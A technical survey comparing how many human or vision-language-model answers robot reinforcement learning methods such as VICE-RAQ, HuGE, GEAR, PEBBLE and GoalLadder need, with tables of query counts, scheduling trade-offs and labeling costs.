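VICE trains its classifier on the user's pictures as examples of success and on the robot's own experience as examples of failure. The failures matter because the policy learns to reach states that the classifier scores highly, including states that it wrongly scores as successes. If the classifier keeps training on the states the policy visits, it learns to reject these false successes.

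According to Singh and colleagues, the original VICE typically used about 50,000 goal examples for tasks with image observations. They reduced this by letting the robot ask questions during training. Their method, VICE-RAQ (the last three letters stand for reinforcement learning with active queries), works as follows:

1. The robot practises for a fixed number of steps.
2. The program finds the new state that the classifier considers most likely to be a success.
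3. The user says whether it is one.
4. If the answer is yes, the program adds the state to the examples of success.

Asking about the most promising state worked better than asking about the one with the most uncertain classification. Most states are obvious failures, and the harmful errors are failures that the classifier labels as successes.

In this method, only a "yes" adds a new example to the data, because VICE already treats every visited state as a failure. In DDLfP, by contrast, every pick sets a goal.

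Singh and colleagues tested VICE-RAQ on a seven-jointed arm that saw only camera images. The user supplied 80 pictures of success for each task, followed by these numbers of yes-or-no labels:

| Task | Labels | Practice time | Success with labels | Success without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 90 minutes | 100% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% |
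| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 60% |

The last column shows VICE with the pictures alone. Adding 25 labels took the mug task from complete failure to complete success, while 50 labels made no measurable difference on the cloth task. The book result is less certain because each percentage comes from only ten trials, so a gap between six successes and ten could be luck.

When Singh and colleagues kept the questions but removed the automatic failure examples, the robot still learned to drape the cloth, but it succeeded with the mug in 60% of trials and with the book in none. An ordinary classifier, trained once on a fixed set of pictures, failed on all three tasks.

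In simulation, ten pictures per task were enough to start with. In all five training runs with active queries, the robot learned to open a cabinet door on nearly every attempt, while some runs without them failed. For the real arm, the user supplied 105 to 155 pictures and labels in total. Singh and colleagues consider around 50 queries per run a non-trivial number and suggest that a better rule for choosing queries could reduce it.

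### Comparisons on real robots

HuGE and GEAR, which ask people to compare two states, have both learned tasks on real robots from fewer than 500 answers.

Torne and colleagues used HuGE to teach a small arm to pick up socks and put them down elsewhere. The arm chose where to grasp and then where to let go, and learned from 64-by-64-pixel images. One person gave about 130 labels. The paper's main text gives the training time as 20 hours, but the appendix gives about 30, so the person answered on average once every 9 or 14 minutes.

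In the second task, the arm drew the letter U in 12 steps. At each step it could move in one of four ways or stay still, so there were 244 million possible sequences. Nearly all of them spoil the drawing, because a wrong stroke stays on the board until the end of the episode. One person gave 150 labels over six hours. There was no formula for judging a U, so two people scored the results from 0 to 10.

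Such a narrow task would be very hard to learn by random exploration, so Torne and colleagues started from five imperfect demonstrations to keep the training time reasonable. The 150 labels were therefore used to improve on the demonstrations, and they don't show how many labels the arm would need to learn to draw from scratch.

Balsells and colleagues tested GEAR on two real robots. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room with obstacles from 453 labels, which 40 online workers gave over eight hours. A robot arm learned to push a bowl between two corners of a small arena from 200 labels, which 22 workers gave in one hour.

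The bowl-pushing robot received a label every 18 seconds on average, at least 30 times as often as the sock-moving arm. Its total was low because its run was short, but labeling still took people's frequent attention. Balsells and colleagues also simplified the learning problem by using camera software to measure positions, so their robots did not have to learn from raw images.

They then compared different groups of people on the simulated four-rooms task:

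| Who answered | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 66 | 445 |
| Volunteers, mostly experts in computing or robotics | 29 | 752 |
| An acquaintance with no technical background | 1 | 327 |
| An expert familiar with the project | 1 | 341 |

Balsells and colleagues found that GEAR could learn from non-experts without performing worse. The numbers are counts of the answers each group gave, not the answers it needed to give, so we can't conclude from them that one acquaintance is more efficient than 29 experts.

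### A kitchen with 109 teachers

The largest human study of HuGE used the simulated kitchen task, with its two cabinets and a microwave. Torne and colleagues recruited 109 volunteers in 13 countries through their acquaintances. Nearly half were between 18 and 24. Each volunteer could answer up to 30 questions, which took about two minutes, on a phone or computer at any time of day. They gave 2,678 labels in total, or about 25 per person.

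The robot learned the task, and learned it better from people's answers than from a simulated user's. Torne and colleagues suggest that people's answers contained more information than the simple score the researchers had written for the simulated user. This fits the earlier Ant result, where people also did better than a simulated user that answered from a hand-written score.

Torne and colleagues ran the study again with four people, who gave 1,670 labels, more than 400 each. The larger group produced better results, which they take as a sign that a wide variety of teachers does no harm. But the larger group also gave 60% more labels, so the two studies don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

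People also taught HuGE two other simulated tasks, giving 660 labels for the four rooms and 2,780 for pushing a puck around walls. In the human experiments, HuGE collected 20 labels after every 50 episodes, a batch size that Torne and colleagues chose by trial. Their tests with a simulated user suggested that about five labels per batch would be enough, so the human totals may be higher than necessary.

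All these totals are far above the ten picks for the valve, partly because HuGE relies on people to judge how close states are to the goal, and partly because opening three things in order takes more exploration than turning one valve. The two differences occur together in these studies, so it's impossible to work out from the counts how much each contributes.

### Clip comparisons, from thousands to fewer

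Early work on clip comparisons used many more queries. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human answers for each of eight simulated robot tasks and nearly matched an algorithm trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated answers, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the true one, perhaps because the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually comes just before success.

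Video games took 5,500 human answers each, and the results were more mixed. For behaviours with no existing reward, the totals were closer to those for the robots:

- 900 answers for a one-legged robot doing backflips
- 800 for a two-legged robot moving forward on one leg
- about 1,300 for a car that keeps level with other cars in a driving game

The researchers themselves gave these answers, so the totals may not apply to people who don't know how the method works.

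The timing of the questions also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the beginning, the learned reward captured only part of the task. Early clips can't cover situations that the agent reaches only after it has improved. In the game Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

Robot manipulation needed many more queries than running, even with a more efficient learning algorithm. PEBBLE, a method from 2021, combines clip comparisons with soft actor-critic, the algorithm that DDLfP uses. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports that PEBBLE needed 25,000 simulated answers to learn to open a drawer, and as many as 50,000 for some tasks.

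Manipulation is difficult partly because it happens in stages. A person can't say where a block should go until the robot has learned to pick it up, so early answers concern only the early stages. A slate of final states has the same limitation.

Hejna and Sadigh reduced the number of answers by starting from earlier tasks. A reward for opening a door has a lot in common with rewards for opening drawers and windows, and a network that has learned those should need only a small adjustment. They trained the reward network's initial weights ψ by repeating three steps:

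1. For each earlier task i, start from ψ and take a small training step on that task's comparisons Dᵢ. This gives adjusted weights ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), where L is the prediction error and α is the size of the step.
2. Measure how well the adjusted network predicts the comparisons for that task.
3. Change ψ to reduce the total error after adjustment, Σ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ).

The resulting network may not be right about any one task, but it becomes right after a little training. On a new task, whenever the user gives new answers, the program resets the network to ψ and trains it on all the answers so far. A version that continued from its latest weights did worse.

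After learning from ten earlier tasks, Hejna and Sadigh's method matched the final performance of an algorithm given the true reward on five of six new tasks, using a twentieth as many answers as PEBBLE. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from that few answers. For a task that had taken 25,000 answers, a twentieth is 1,250, which would take between one and two hours at the pace of Christiano's contractors. This made it practical to use real people, and Hejna and Sadigh also demonstrated the method on a real robot arm.

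The saving applies only to the answers for the new task. In the simulated tests, a program generated the comparisons for the ten earlier tasks from their known rewards, which somebody had already written. Training on earlier tasks is worthwhile for a robot that will learn many related tasks, but it doesn't help someone who wants to teach a robot a single unusual one.

Choosing questions more carefully has reduced the number of queries less than one might expect. Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which several reward networks disagreed, and on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Hejna and Sadigh argue that methods for selecting questions have not been much more efficient than random choice in practice. They reduced the number of queries by learning from earlier tasks instead.

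### The counts side by side

The table gives the number of answers in each experiment and what the system had before the first question.

| Task and method | Who answered | Query type | Answers | Prior data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve, real hand, DDLfP | one operator | pick from 11 states | 10 | none |
| Valve, real hand, VICE | nobody | none | 0 | 20 success pictures |
| Double pendulum, DDLfP | simulated user | pick from 5 states | 1 | none |
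| Simulated running, DDLfP | simulated user | pick from 5 states | 100 per robot | none |
| Simulated running, clip comparisons | simulated user | choose between 2 clips | 750 per robot | none |
| Eight simulated robot tasks, clip comparisons | mostly contractors | choose between 2 clips | 700 per task | none |
| Backflip, clip comparisons | researchers | choose between 2 clips | 900 | none |
| Video games, clip comparisons | contractors | choose between 2 clips | 5,500 per game | none |
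| Mug, cloth and book, VICE-RAQ | a user | success or failure | 25, 50 and 75 | 80 success pictures per task |
| Moving socks, HuGE | one person | which of 2 states is closer | about 130 | goal, 5 demonstrations |
| Drawing a U, HuGE | one person | which of 2 states is closer | 150 | goal, 5 demonstrations |
| Simulated kitchen, HuGE | 109 volunteers | which of 2 states is closer | 2,678 | goal |
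| Crossing a room, GEAR | 40 online workers | which of 2 states is closer | 453 | goal, about 10 demonstrations |
| Pushing a bowl, GEAR | 22 online workers | which of 2 states is closer | 200 | goal, about 10 demonstrations |
| Simulated manipulation, PEBBLE | simulated user | choose between 2 clips | up to 50,000 per task | none |
| Simulated manipulation, few-shot method | simulated user | choose between 2 clips | a twentieth of PEBBLE's | comparisons from 10 earlier tasks |

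Three pairs of rows can be compared directly. The two valve rows use the same robot and task, so they show that ten picks could replace 20 pictures. The two rows for simulated running also share their tasks but use different learning algorithms. The PEBBLE and few-shot rows share their benchmark tasks and learning algorithm, and differ mainly in the use of data from earlier tasks.

The other rows differ in too many ways to compare directly. For example, the ten picks for the valve task and the 2,678 labels for the kitchen task come from different robots and kinds of question, and neither experiment looked for the smallest number of queries that would have worked.

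## What happens when the user is asked less often?

Training a robot requires answers from a person and practice by the robot. A program can often ask for fewer answers by letting the robot practise longer between questions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how hard answers and practice are to obtain, and on how much progress the robot can make without the user.

### Human and machine time on the valve

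With a query every 10,000 steps, the ten queries on the valve span about 100,000 steps, or 500 episodes. Hartikainen and colleagues fitted them into the first four hours, so the hand must have gathered roughly 25,000 steps per hour, versus 36,000 without pauses. The figures below are calculated rather than measured, assuming the same pace for the whole run and 15 seconds per pick.

| | First four hours | Last four hours |
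|---|---|---|
| Episodes | about 500 | about 500 |
| Queries | 10 | 0 |
| Final states the user saw | 100 | 0 |
| User's time | 2.5 minutes | 0 |

On these assumptions, the user worked for about 0.5% of the eight hours.

The last four hours needed no queries because, once the goal is right, the robot only has to learn to reach it reliably, and its own recordings supply the step counts for that. Stopping the questions too early would train the robot on the wrong goal. If the goal had still been at 135 degrees after the tenth pick, the hand would have spent those four hours learning to turn the valve reliably to that angle.

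### Longer intervals between questions

Hartikainen and colleagues tried only one query interval on the valve. Torne and colleagues tested four with HuGE in the simulated four-rooms task, where a simulated user compared states after every 1, 15, 100 or 500 episodes. With longer intervals, the robot needed fewer labels but more practice steps to succeed. Balsells and colleagues found the same trade-off with GEAR.

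If the program asks b questions after every k episodes, and the robot needs N episodes in total, the user gives about b·N/k answers. Making k five times larger would cut the answers to a fifth if N stayed the same. In practice N grows, because the robot spends longer acting on old advice. The user still gives fewer answers overall as long as N grows by a smaller factor than k.

When the user picks the goal directly, as in DDLfP, this saving ends sooner, because the goal can move only when the user answers. Suppose the goal has to advance eight times, and the hand needs 50 episodes of practice at each goal before it can go further.

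| Query interval | Picks | Episodes of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 episodes | 40 | 400 |
| 50 episodes | 8 | 400 |
| 200 episodes | 8 | 1,600 |
| 500 episodes | 8 | 4,000 |

In this invented case, the best interval is the time it takes to master a goal. Asking every 10 episodes wastes picks, since four times out of five the user can only keep the current goal, and asking every 200 wastes practice without saving any picks. A real hand would need more practice at some goals than at others, so no fixed interval would be ideal throughout.

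A goal selector relaxes this limit because the robot can move on to new states between rounds. In the test with a frozen selector, the robot kept learning after the answers stopped, but much more slowly.

Users can also reduce their work by answering only the easy questions. Torne and colleagues tested this with a simulated user that skipped any pair of states whose distances to the goal were too similar. The robot still learned the task when the user compared only states whose distances differed by about a room's width, but it learned more slowly as the user skipped more pairs.

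### Several answers at a time

Torne and colleagues also varied the number of questions per round, collecting 1, 5, 20 or 100 labels in the same four rooms. The robot needed about as much practice with 5 labels per round as with 20 or 100, so a user who gave 100 did roughly 20 times as much work as one who gave 5, for almost no benefit. The robot learned much more slowly with one label per round.

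Torne and colleagues conclude that five labels are enough to learn which direction to explore, and that further labels repeat the same information. This makes sense because all the questions in a round concern states the robot has already visited, so more comparisons can't reveal anything about rooms it hasn't found. But the four-rooms state is only a pair of coordinates, and a selector that works from camera images may need more labels per round.

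The spacing between rounds can vary. Christiano and colleagues asked questions less often as training went on, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps so far. With this schedule, the user gives as many answers between steps 100,000 and 200,000 as between steps 200,000 and 400,000. This provides a usable reward early on and leaves some questions for situations that only a skilled agent reaches.

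A program could instead wait to ask until the answers would be informative enough. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proposes such a rule for learning a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. The program collects pairs of attempts without asking about them, and tracks how much the pairs could reveal about the weights. When this measure has grown by a chosen factor, 1 + C, the program selects the most informative pairs and asks about them all at once, so several people can answer in parallel.

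The number of rounds then grows only with the logarithm of the amount of practice. For C = 1, their bound implies that ten times as much practice adds at most about 3.3 rounds per feature. In exchange, the guarantee on performance during learning is weaker by a factor of about √(1 + C). A round can contain many questions, so fewer rounds may not mean fewer questions. In the worst case, the number of questions must still grow in proportion to the amount of practice. In a simulated cart-pole task with synthetic answers, the method used far fewer questions than asking in every round, and it reached the highest performance of the three versions tested.

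Their rule doesn't transfer directly to DDLfP, which has no list of features and no model of what it has yet to learn. A rough equivalent would be to ask the user only after the hand reaches its current goal in most episodes. That would approximate the best interval in the invented table without anyone having to know that interval in advance.

### No questions at all

At the far end of the scale, the system sets its own goals. Hartikainen and colleagues call this version DDLUS, for unsupervised dynamical distance learning. It replaces the user's pick with

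g = the recent state s with the largest d(s₀, s)

where s₀ is the starting state and d is the learned distance. The program considers every state in the distance network's recent experience, which is 10,000 to 100,000 states depending on the task, rather than a slate of five.

The goal keeps changing for two reasons. As the policy trains, it may find a quicker route to the goal, so the goal is no longer the farthest state. The random actions at the end of each episode may also take the robot to a farther state. Either way, the program picks a new, harder goal for the robot.

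Hartikainen and colleagues compared DDLUS with DIAYN, a method that Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, designed to learn many different skills without a reward. DIAYN draws a skill number z at random before each episode, and the policy takes it as an input. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and guesses which skill is running. The reward is

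r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p is the skill's chance of being drawn. The policy therefore earns more by visiting states that reveal the skill. With ten equally likely skills, the reward is 0 when the discriminator is guessing, 2.20 when it is 90% sure and 2.29 when it is 99% sure.

Once two skills are easy to tell apart, DIAYN gives almost no extra reward for making them more different. Its two-legged robot learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. Its four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line.

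On the three running robots, DDLUS learned behaviours that carried the robot farther from its starting point than DIAYN's did, and in different directions. But distance travelled is close to what DDLUS maximises, while DIAYN's objective doesn't specifically reward it. A backflip that lands on the starting spot is a good DIAYN skill but scores zero for distance. Hartikainen and colleagues accept this criticism as reasonable, and note that they took the form of the comparison from the DIAYN work. The results are good evidence that a robot can learn to run without being told to, but they don't establish that DDLUS is better at finding useful skills in general.

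Setting distant goals works for running because the farthest state happens to resemble what people want. It would fail for a hand that has to stop turning a valve at 90 degrees but can turn it further. The farthest state might also be a pose with tangled fingers that is hard to reach and useless.

With each pick, the user indicates which of the hard-to-reach states is worth reaching. For a running robot, this is mostly a direction, and choosing one of eight compass directions takes only 3 bits. DDLfP used 100 picks per running robot, which suggests that many of them went into moving the goal farther out, which the robot can partly do by itself. A hybrid method might occasionally ask the user for a direction and then choose the farthest state in that direction, but Hartikainen and colleagues did not report testing one.

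### The time an answer takes

When effort is measured by counting answers, a glance at two pictures counts as much as a long study of a slate. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of robots learning from people and found that the number of answers was the most common measure of people's feedback. Five of the studies measured mental workload, and one looked at the timing of feedback.

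Simple comparisons take a few seconds each in the studies that report times. People in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took 3 to 5 seconds to compare each pair of clips, and the experiments required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Volunteers in HuGE's kitchen study took less than 4 seconds per label. Balsells and colleagues' online workers took about 15 seconds per useful answer, including time spent on check questions.

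A method can take less of the user's time in total even though each answer takes longer. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) shows the user many states at once on a map that places similar states together. The user circles a few groups and ranks them. Ranking four groups of 50 states gives 15,000 comparisons between individual states, though many of these comparisons are nearly the same.

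Zhang, Carroll and colleagues compared ranking groups with single comparisons on simulated robots that had to reach a particular pose or position, such as a two-legged robot standing on its head. To match the best result from single comparisons, ranking groups took 1,800 seconds instead of 12,489 for the headstand, and 1,330 instead of 3,345 for an arm reaching for a dot. Simulated users gave nearly all the answers. The researchers estimated the ranking times from a few rounds with real people and assumed 3 seconds for each single comparison, so the speedups of 7 and 2.5 times are approximate.

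### Waiting, resets and being on call

Answering queries may be the smallest part of a person's work for a robot. If someone has to put the object back by hand after every episode, and each reset takes 10 seconds, the 50 episodes between two picks require more than eight minutes of resetting, compared with perhaps 15 seconds for the pick. Asking less often would increase the person's total work here, because the robot would practice longer and need more resets. The bowl-pushing robot in the GEAR study needed only about one nudge every 30 minutes. Preparing the scene is separate work that the user does once, for example to photograph the finished task for a classifier.

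Slow answers also lengthen training if querying is synchronous, meaning that training stops until the user responds. If the user of the valve robot had taken five minutes to notice each query, ten queries would have added 50 minutes to the run. The user also has to stay available for four hours, even though answering the queries takes only two and a half minutes in total.

In asynchronous querying, the robot keeps practising and the program uses each answer when it arrives. Christiano and colleagues, Torne and colleagues, and Balsells and colleagues all collected answers this way. Nobody has to be on call, and many people can share the job, as 40 did for GEAR's wheeled robot.

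The drawback is that answers arrive at uneven times. Christiano and colleagues attribute their one-legged robot's irregular progress to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule. They also suspect that bursts of answers concentrated too many labels on a narrow range of situations. In DDLfP, a state the user chooses late may also no longer be among the recent ones that the distance network trains on. For the robot hand, those states come from the last 500 episodes, so a 20-minute delay would do little harm, but for the simulated four-legged robot they can come from as few as the last ten.

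The user could also decide when to give feedback. In a virtual-reality experiment, Coroiu and colleagues compared volunteered feedback with feedback the system requested on how a robot moved near people. The volunteered feedback better reflected people's sense of safety. The study was about comfort rather than goals, but a button for volunteering feedback could let a valve operator save a good position on sight, instead of hoping that it appears on the next slate.

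### What the best interval depends on

A simple formula combines the two kinds of effort:

cost = (price per answer × number of answers) + (price per hour × hours of practice)

In a video game experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a day of computing cost about $25, and 5,000 human answers took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The two costs were already similar, so the researchers saw little point in reducing the number of answers much further.

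The next table applies the formula to three invented schedules that follow the pattern in the four-rooms tests. An answer costs 4 cents, roughly what Balsells and colleagues paid per question. An hour of practice costs $20 on a real robot and 5 cents in simulation, assuming a computer that costs $1 an hour runs the simulation 20 times faster than real time. In the last column, one busy user answers the real robot's questions, and each interruption costs an extra $1.25, or five minutes at $15 an hour.

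| Questions | Answers | Practice | Simulation | Robot, online workers | Robot, one busy user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 400 | 10 hours | $16.50 | **$216** | $716 |
| Occasional | 150 | 16 hours | $6.80 | $326 | **$514** |
| Rare | 60 | 40 hours | **$4.40** | $802 | $877 |

The cheapest schedule, in bold, differs by column. In simulation, practice is almost free, so asking rarely is cheaper. On the robot, 30 extra hours of practice cost far more than the answers they save. Torne and colleagues also recommend saving labels in simulation and asking more often on a real robot, where practice is usually the bottleneck.

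The busy user changes the result because interruptions raise the price per answer. Asking five questions at each interruption would spread the $1.25 over five answers, and frequent questions would again be cheapest, at $316. Paying someone to stand by the robot, by contrast, favours asking more often and finishing sooner, because that cost rises with the hours of practice, however few questions there are.

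### Practice before the first question

A robot can also do some of its practising before anyone has chosen a task. Eysenbach and colleagues trained DIAYN skills without a reward, took the skill that scored best on a new task and continued training from there. This was faster than starting from scratch on all three running robots. But their learning curves don't include the earlier practice, which they assume is free or shared among many tasks.

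On a real robot, the cost of general practice has to be shared across tasks. If 20 hours of practice cost $400 and save five hours, or $100, on each later task, the practice pays for itself at the fourth task. A robot that will only ever turn one valve should train on that task from the start.

Balsells and colleagues found that recording even random driving before training helps. More of this data gave GEAR a larger set of states to treat as reachable. DDLfP can't yet benefit from such data because its distance network needs recordings of the current policy.

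Like practice, knowledge of the task can replace some of the user's answers. Hejna and Sadigh's twentyfold saving came from comparisons on related tasks. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) instead starts from a reward that is only partly right and uses people's answers to correct it. Five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot opening a window, with 20 queries every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps, or 400 in total. The method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, which performed poorly with so few answers. However, the screen also showed the volunteers each clip's total reward as a rough guide, which a user with a new task would not have.

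Most of the ten picks in the valve task had to move the goal forward in stages, with practice in between. If the hand had already learned through practice to turn the valve to any angle, the picks would only need to identify the target. Three error-free picks from well-chosen slates could do that to within a degree, and the user could make them one after another in under a minute.

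## Can an AI model answer the queries instead of the user?

An AI model can answer many of the queries if a picture shows whether the task is done and the options look clearly different. The user describes the task in a sentence, such as "open the drawer". A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, then compares pictures of what the robot has done.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used Google's Gemini-Pro to answer the queries instead of a user. Their program draws two random images from the robot's past and asks the model to describe each one and say how they differ with respect to the goal. It then sends that description back and asks for a 0 if the first image is better, a 1 if the second is better, or a −1 if the model can't tell which is better or finds no difference. The program discards every −1 and uses the other answers to fit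 a reward with the Bradley-Terry model.

On six of seven simulated tasks, an AI model's answers worked at least as well as answers computed from the task's true score. Each task required up to 20,000 queries, which would take a person about 22 hours to answer at four seconds each.

Wang and colleagues also asked the model to score single images from 0 to 1, which worked worse than comparisons on every task. But *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ratings make better use of a model than comparisons do, so it isn't settled which type of query works best.

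### From model answers to a goal state

GoalLadder, the method of Zakharov and Whiteson, is closer to DDLfP because the answers select a goal state. On robot tasks, the program goes through these steps every 500 steps of practice:

1. It draws five random images from the latest episode.
2. It shows the model each image next to the current best goal. The prompt asks what each image shows, whether they differ in terms of the task, and which one achieves it better.
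3. If the model prefers the new image, that image joins the list of candidate goals. If the model prefers the old one or can't decide, the program discards the new image.
4. The program draws five pairs of candidates, asks the same questions and updates each candidate's rating.

The top-rated candidate periodically becomes the goal. The ratings work like Elo ratings in chess. Candidate i, with rating eᵢ, has an expected score against candidate j of

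Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((eⱼ − eᵢ)/400))

and its rating changes by 32 times the difference between its actual and expected scores. Suppose a candidate rated 1,000 meets one rated 1,100, with the usual chess scores of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Its expected score is 0.36, so it gains about 20 points if it wins and loses about 12 if it doesn't.

One wrong answer moves a rating only slightly. If the model is right 80% of the time, the majority of five answers about the same pair is wrong only about 6% of the time. But this assumes the errors are independent. If a shadow makes a closed drawer look open, the model may make the same mistake every time.

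A separate network compresses each camera image to 16 numbers, and the program computes the reward from the straight-line distance between the current image's numbers and the goal's. It rescales the reward to between 0 and 1 and raises it to the 20th power, so 0.9 becomes 0.12 and 0.5 becomes about one millionth. Nearly all the reward therefore comes from images close to the goal. The distance measures how similar two images look, and Zakharov and Whiteson acknowledge that this similarity can be a poor guide to progress. Dynamical distance also needs only a goal image, so it could in principle be used instead.

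GoalLadder succeeded in about 95% of attempts, averaged over seven simulated tasks, compared with 45% for RL-VLM-F. This comparison is somewhat unfair to RL-VLM-F, which had far fewer queries than its designers gave it. GoalLadder needed about 4,500 queries per robot task, whereas PEBBLE needed about 15,000 error-free answers to perform as well.

### How often the models are right

A model's accuracy depends mainly on how different the images are. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on pairs of frames from recordings of successful attempts, where the later frame should show more progress. The last column below is calculated from the paper's averages and treats an undecided reply as carrying no information.

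| Frames apart | Undecided | Correct when decided | Information per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% | 0.01 bits |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% | 0.11 bits |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% | 0.26 bits |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% | 0.48 bits |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% | 0.70 bits |

A query about very different frames carries roughly 70 times as much information as one about nearly identical frames. Very different frames also make the query fairly easy to answer, because a successful attempt contains few of the odd poses that an untrained robot gets into.

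*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on up to ten tasks, with 100 questions per task. Guessing would be right half the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 70% to 91% of the time, depending on the task, while Gemma 3 12B was close to chance on all ten. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

Most such tests measure agreement with a simulator's score rather than with people, but *PRIMT* (2025) used labels from human experts and also found that accuracy generally rose as the visible difference grew. Disagreeing with the score isn't always a mistake. When a simulated robot had to sweep a cube into a hole, Wang and colleagues got better results from the model's answers than from answers based on the true score. They suspect this is because the score also rewarded grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

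The wording of the question also affects the model's answers. When Wu and colleagues started from the RL-VLM-F prompt, the model tended to choose whichever option came last, and it attributed details of one image to the other. Prompting it to analyse each option separately before comparing them largely removed both problems.

Specialised training is another way to improve accuracy. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. They created comparisons without asking people, for example by pairing a success with a failure, or a recording with a copy that partly runs backwards. Their model was 32% better, in relative terms, than earlier reward models at telling successful attempts from poor ones.

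### Ranking a whole slate

A model can also rank several images in one query. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images at a time. They fitted a reward with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking of five images as a series of picks, first the best of the five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on. Each pick follows the noisy choice formula from earlier. The table shows average success rates over five runs on simulated tasks.

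| Source of the reward | Model calls | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one call each | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, two calls each (RL-VLM-F) | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of 3 | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 4 | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 5 | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| True reward | 0 | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Longer rankings did not consistently help, and results varied so much between runs that most differences between the formats could be due to chance. The gap between the model's answers and the true reward is much clearer for the door and the button. With a quarter as many rankings of three, the average on the drawer fell to 49%, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%.

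The drawer results also depend heavily on the setup. RL-VLM-F opened the drawer in 92% of attempts here but only 34% in tests by Wu and colleagues, who used a different model and different images.

### Tasks that models find hard

Models have difficulty judging small movements because these barely change the picture. A pressed button looks much like an unpressed one, and in the frame tests the models were undecided on 45% of the button pairs even when the two images were more than 30 frames apart. A goal-setting method has the same difficulty near the end of training, when most of the options are close to the goal.

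Contact is also hard to judge from images because the robot's arm often hides the object. Wang and colleagues and Katkuri and colleagues both made the simulated robot transparent in the images. This gives the model a clear view of the drawer but removes evidence of whether the gripper is holding the handle. Even so, Katkuri and colleagues had to try various camera positions, and they report that the models struggled most with grasping. With a real robot, a program would have to edit the arm out of every image.

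Soft objects can also be difficult for a model to judge. Gemini-Pro judged a folded cloth so poorly that Wang and colleagues switched to GPT-4V for that task.

Some tasks can't be judged from single images. The method in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) shows the model three frames from each clip, because one frame doesn't capture enough of the behaviour. Chen and colleagues give the example of moving clockwise around a ring, where no position is closer to the goal than any other. Scoring each position failed, but the agent learned the task when a network trained on model answers compared the agent's current position with an earlier one and rewarded progress.

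### The cost of a model's answers

AI models don't get tired, but they can be slow. In the drawer experiment by Wu and colleagues, a large open model took about 30 seconds per query, far longer than a person needs to compare two clips. Much of that time was wasted on undecided replies.

They therefore trained a small network on past replies to predict whether the model would give a decisive reply for a given pair. The program multiplies this probability by the expected information from an answer, and queries the pairs with the highest products. Reaching a 30% success rate on the drawer took 960 queries and 9.1 hours with this method, compared with 1,640 queries and 13.6 hours with RL-VLM-F. The number of usable answers was almost the same, at 676 and 729, so most of the saving came from avoiding undecided replies.

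The choice of pairs to ask about made a large difference in a further test, in which a program imitated the models' error rates. The robot's final success rate was 14% with random pairs, 21% with pairs chosen only for how informative they were, 70% with pairs chosen only for whether the model could probably decide between them, and 81% with both criteria.

The method also worked on a real robot arm, which learned to open a drawer from 720 comparisons, open a window from 660 and push a ball from 500. All the answers came from Qwen3-VL-8B, which is small enough to run on a local workstation. Katkuri and colleagues had no success with the same model on a simulated reaching task, so the surrounding method probably matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues also used a rough reward that a model had written as code, to get the robot moving usefully before the comparisons took over.

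Someone had to put the object back by hand after every 50 steps, though nobody had to answer queries. The drawer task took 18,200 steps, or about 364 resets.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to the user

A hybrid method lets a model handle the clear cases and asks a person about the rest. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues developed two versions of this method, in *Preference VLM* (2025) and *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026).

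Both use a small model that scores how well an image matches the task description. It takes less than a hundredth of a second per comparison, while a large vision-language model takes about five seconds. The program adds up the scores over each of two clips and labels the clip with the higher total as better. These labels are often wrong, so the program checks them against the reward network it is training:

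- If the network broadly agrees with a label, the program keeps it.
- If the network gives the label a probability below about one in 1,000, the program reverses it.
- If the probability is in between, the case counts as doubtful, and the program can send it to the user.

The user's answers train the reward network and correct the small model. In the 2026 version, the program starts with 250 answers from the user, then sends the user at most 32 of every 128 new pairs.

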